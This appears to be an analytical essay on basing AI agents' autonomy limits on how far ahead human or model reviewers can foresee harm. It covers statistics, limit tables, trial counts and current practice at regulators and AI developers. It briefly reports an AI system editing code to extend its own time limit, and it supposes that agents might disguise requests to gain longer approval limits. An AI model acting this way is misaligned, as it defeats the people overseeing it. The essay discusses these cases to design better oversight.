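The analysis can also overstate reliability. The same study combined two sets of six options to make 36 versions of the text around its test questions. Treating these as 36 unrelated versions would have raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629. Researchers who test 24 combinations of domain and action type would have to analyse them as 6 × 4 to avoid the same mistake.

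Two precautions from *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) would also help. The method can produce a negative estimate of variance, although a true variance is never negative. The study sets these estimates to zero but reports them, because a negative estimate means the test couldn't separate a factor from noise, and the factor may still matter. The study also runs its analysis on simulated data with no effect, to see how much variation the method finds anyway. For foresight, researchers could simulate evaluators who have the same horizon in every domain.

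The hardest requirement to meet is measuring enough domains. If six domains gave a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.2, even if every horizon were measured perfectly. Thirty domains would narrow it to between 0.4 and 0.7. Adding more evaluators wouldn't narrow it.

Whether this matters depends on how the result will be used. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* describes this choice as treating a factor as random or fixed. A company that will use agents only in those six domains can treat the domains as fixed and needs no estimate for others. Someone who claims that a single horizon works in general has to treat the six domains as a very small random sample.

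### The average, the minimum or a table

Once a company knows the horizons for its own types of action, it has to turn them into a limit. Suppose its evaluators have these four (invented) horizons:

| Action class | Horizon | With a limit of 101 minutes | With a limit of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting in public | 5 minutes | 20 times too long | Exact |
| Changing who has access | 30 minutes | 3.4 times too long | 6 times too short |
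| Emailing customers | 4 hours | 2.4 times too short | 48 times too short |
| Editing files with saved versions | 2 days | 29 times too short | 576 times too short |

The geometric mean of the four horizons, the natural average for quantities that vary by factors, is about 101 minutes. A limit set there would be too long for two classes and needlessly short for the other two. The ordinary average, about 13 hours, would be too long for three of the four classes.

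The minimum horizon, 5 minutes, is a safe limit for every class in the test. But if most of the agent's work is editing files, this limit would waste a lot of specialists' time, because they would have to review edits that an ordinary evaluator could judge two days ahead. It also may not be safe for a class that nobody tested. If horizons have a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, the shortest of 50 classes will typically be about a quarter of the shortest of 4, so the minimum would probably keep falling as the company tested more classes.

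A table gives each class its own limit. This avoids both problems for the classes it covers, but the company needs more data and a reliable way to tell which class an action belongs to. If a public post passes as a file edit, the evaluator will apply a limit 576 times too long. This could easily happen with the request to run "python3 setup.py", because the command could belong to almost any class. An agent whose training rewards approvals might also learn to make its requests look as if they belong to the class with the longest limit.

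It is therefore safer to classify actions by facts the agent can't misdescribe, such as the tool, the destination and the permissions. Actions that don't fit any class could get the shortest limit or be refused automatically. A company that can't manage four limits could use two, with 5 minutes for posts and access changes and 4 hours for emails and edits. Neither limit would be too long for the actions it covers, and emails and edits would get 48 times as long as they would under a single 5-minute limit.

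In each case, the limit should be the lower end of the horizon's confidence interval. If the estimate for emails is 4 hours but the interval starts at 90 minutes, the sensible limit is 90 minutes.

Setting a limit may change the horizon it was based on. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that the level of autonomy determines what users have to supervise. Someone who tested well on single actions may do worse when a four-hour limit means reviewing them in batches. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. The company should therefore measure the horizon again once the limit is in use.

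The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments run by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### How many trials a limit needs

Before relying on a limit, a company needs to know how often evaluators fail at the distance it allows. If they fail with probability *f*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

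The trials also have to be varied. Suppose the 300 actions consist of 30 scenarios with ten versions each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide only as much information as about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 5%.

Covering every class of action matters even more. If the company draws its 300 actions at random and public posts make up 2% of the agent's work, only about 6 of the trials will involve a post. Evaluators could succeed on all six and still have a failure rate of up to 39% on posts. The overall measured failure rate could be below 1% even if evaluators fail on a third of posts. Testing four classes with 300 trials each takes 1,200 trials, far fewer than measuring a whole horizon profile, because each class needs testing only at its own limit.

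Mistakes in the answer key can ruin such a test. METR warns of this problem in measuring AI time horizons at 99% reliability, which requires that much less than 1% of tasks have faulty labels. If 2% of a test's "safe" and "harmful" labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator will appear to fail 2% of the time, so their horizon at 99% reliability will appear to be zero.

All these figures apply only to cases like those in the test. They say nothing about an attacker who can search for the exceptions.

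### How organizations limit agents now

Governments and companies limit agent autonomy according to the type of action, the agent's permissions and whether someone can undo a mistake. None of the main examples from 2025 and 2026 appears to base a limit on how far ahead evaluators can judge.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is among the most detailed official guidance. It lists factors for assessing risk, such as whether an agent can change data or only read it, whether its changes are reversible, and how much freedom it has. None of these factors concerns a reviewer's foresight. The framework recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusing by default any action that no approval policy covers.

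IMDA recommends checking the reviewers. Organizations can track how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how long they take to decide. A very low rejection rate or very quick decisions may be signs of rubber-stamping. However, a reviewer could take a long time, reject many requests and still foresee nothing beyond the next step.

One of the framework's case studies works much like a table of limits. The automation company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

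| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Proposes a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The middle group of requests depends on how well engineers foresee the effects of a fix. Dayos considered whether review was practical, but the case study gives no figures on how accurate the engineers' approvals are. Measuring the engineers' foresight horizon could show which requests belong in that group.

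In another case study, the length of an approval varies with the type of action. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. A permanent approval requires much more foresight, since the user has to anticipate every later use. CodeBuddy reduces this problem by asking again if a later command looks suspicious, even when the user has approved the same pattern.

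Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US take a similar approach in joint guidance that CISA (2026) released in May. TechInformed reports that they want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. According to CyberScoop, the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organizations should start with low-risk tasks and allow more autonomy as their security controls mature. Organizations could reasonably also require evidence about their reviewers' judgement before allowing more autonomy.

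AI developers limit agents' autonomy mostly by restricting what they can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the company's programming agent, Codex, by default has no network access and works in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually contains only the current project. Under one common setting, Codex needs approval only to go outside the sandbox.

Another AI model can answer an agent's requests for approval in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

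The reviewing model exercises foresight, since it considers an action's likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial cases and found that it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations nobody had asked for. They didn't report how the refusal rate varied with the distance to the harm. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. A bad edit there may do no damage until someone releases the software weeks later.

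Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If Claude Code can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. These limits are fixed numbers, but they count blocked actions and don't measure how far ahead the classifier can foresee consequences.

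Anthropic's comparison of human testers with the classifier is closer to what a horizon-based limit needs than anything in the official guidance, although it reports catch rates without distances. Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. People may think further ahead when they see a whole plan, or plans may give them more to disagree with. A crossed test that included both single actions and plans could help distinguish these explanations.

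The most common single number in practice is a cap on steps. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents that are in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The developers they interviewed said they limited steps because problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. These reasons concern the agent or its task, so a ten-step cap isn't evidence that evaluators can see ten steps ahead. The survey ended in October 2025, and typical caps may be higher now.

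Pan and colleagues also found teams that directly limited the damage an agent could do. One agent could only read from the live system and write reports for engineers. Other teams checked an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them. These measures reduce how far ahead an evaluator must see, so they help even when nobody has measured the evaluator's horizon.

Actual use varies far more than one would expect from a single cap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about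 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, and it advises governments not to require approval for every action. Watching and stepping in offers no protection against an action that does permanent damage immediately.

Such actions appear to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents using its models through its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Claude classified 73% as having some human involvement, though it tended to overestimate this. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo, so the share of irreversible actions could rise as agents spread to other work.

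If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible occurred at random, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make them rarer in most tasks and more common in a few. Anthropic judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed combinations like deleting a backup and then the original.

The same figure makes the sample-size problem worse. A company that sampled actions at random would need about 37,500 of them to get 300 irreversible ones, and most of those 300 would probably be harmless emails. It would have to find or invent dangerous cases, as OpenAI did because its own traffic contained too few.
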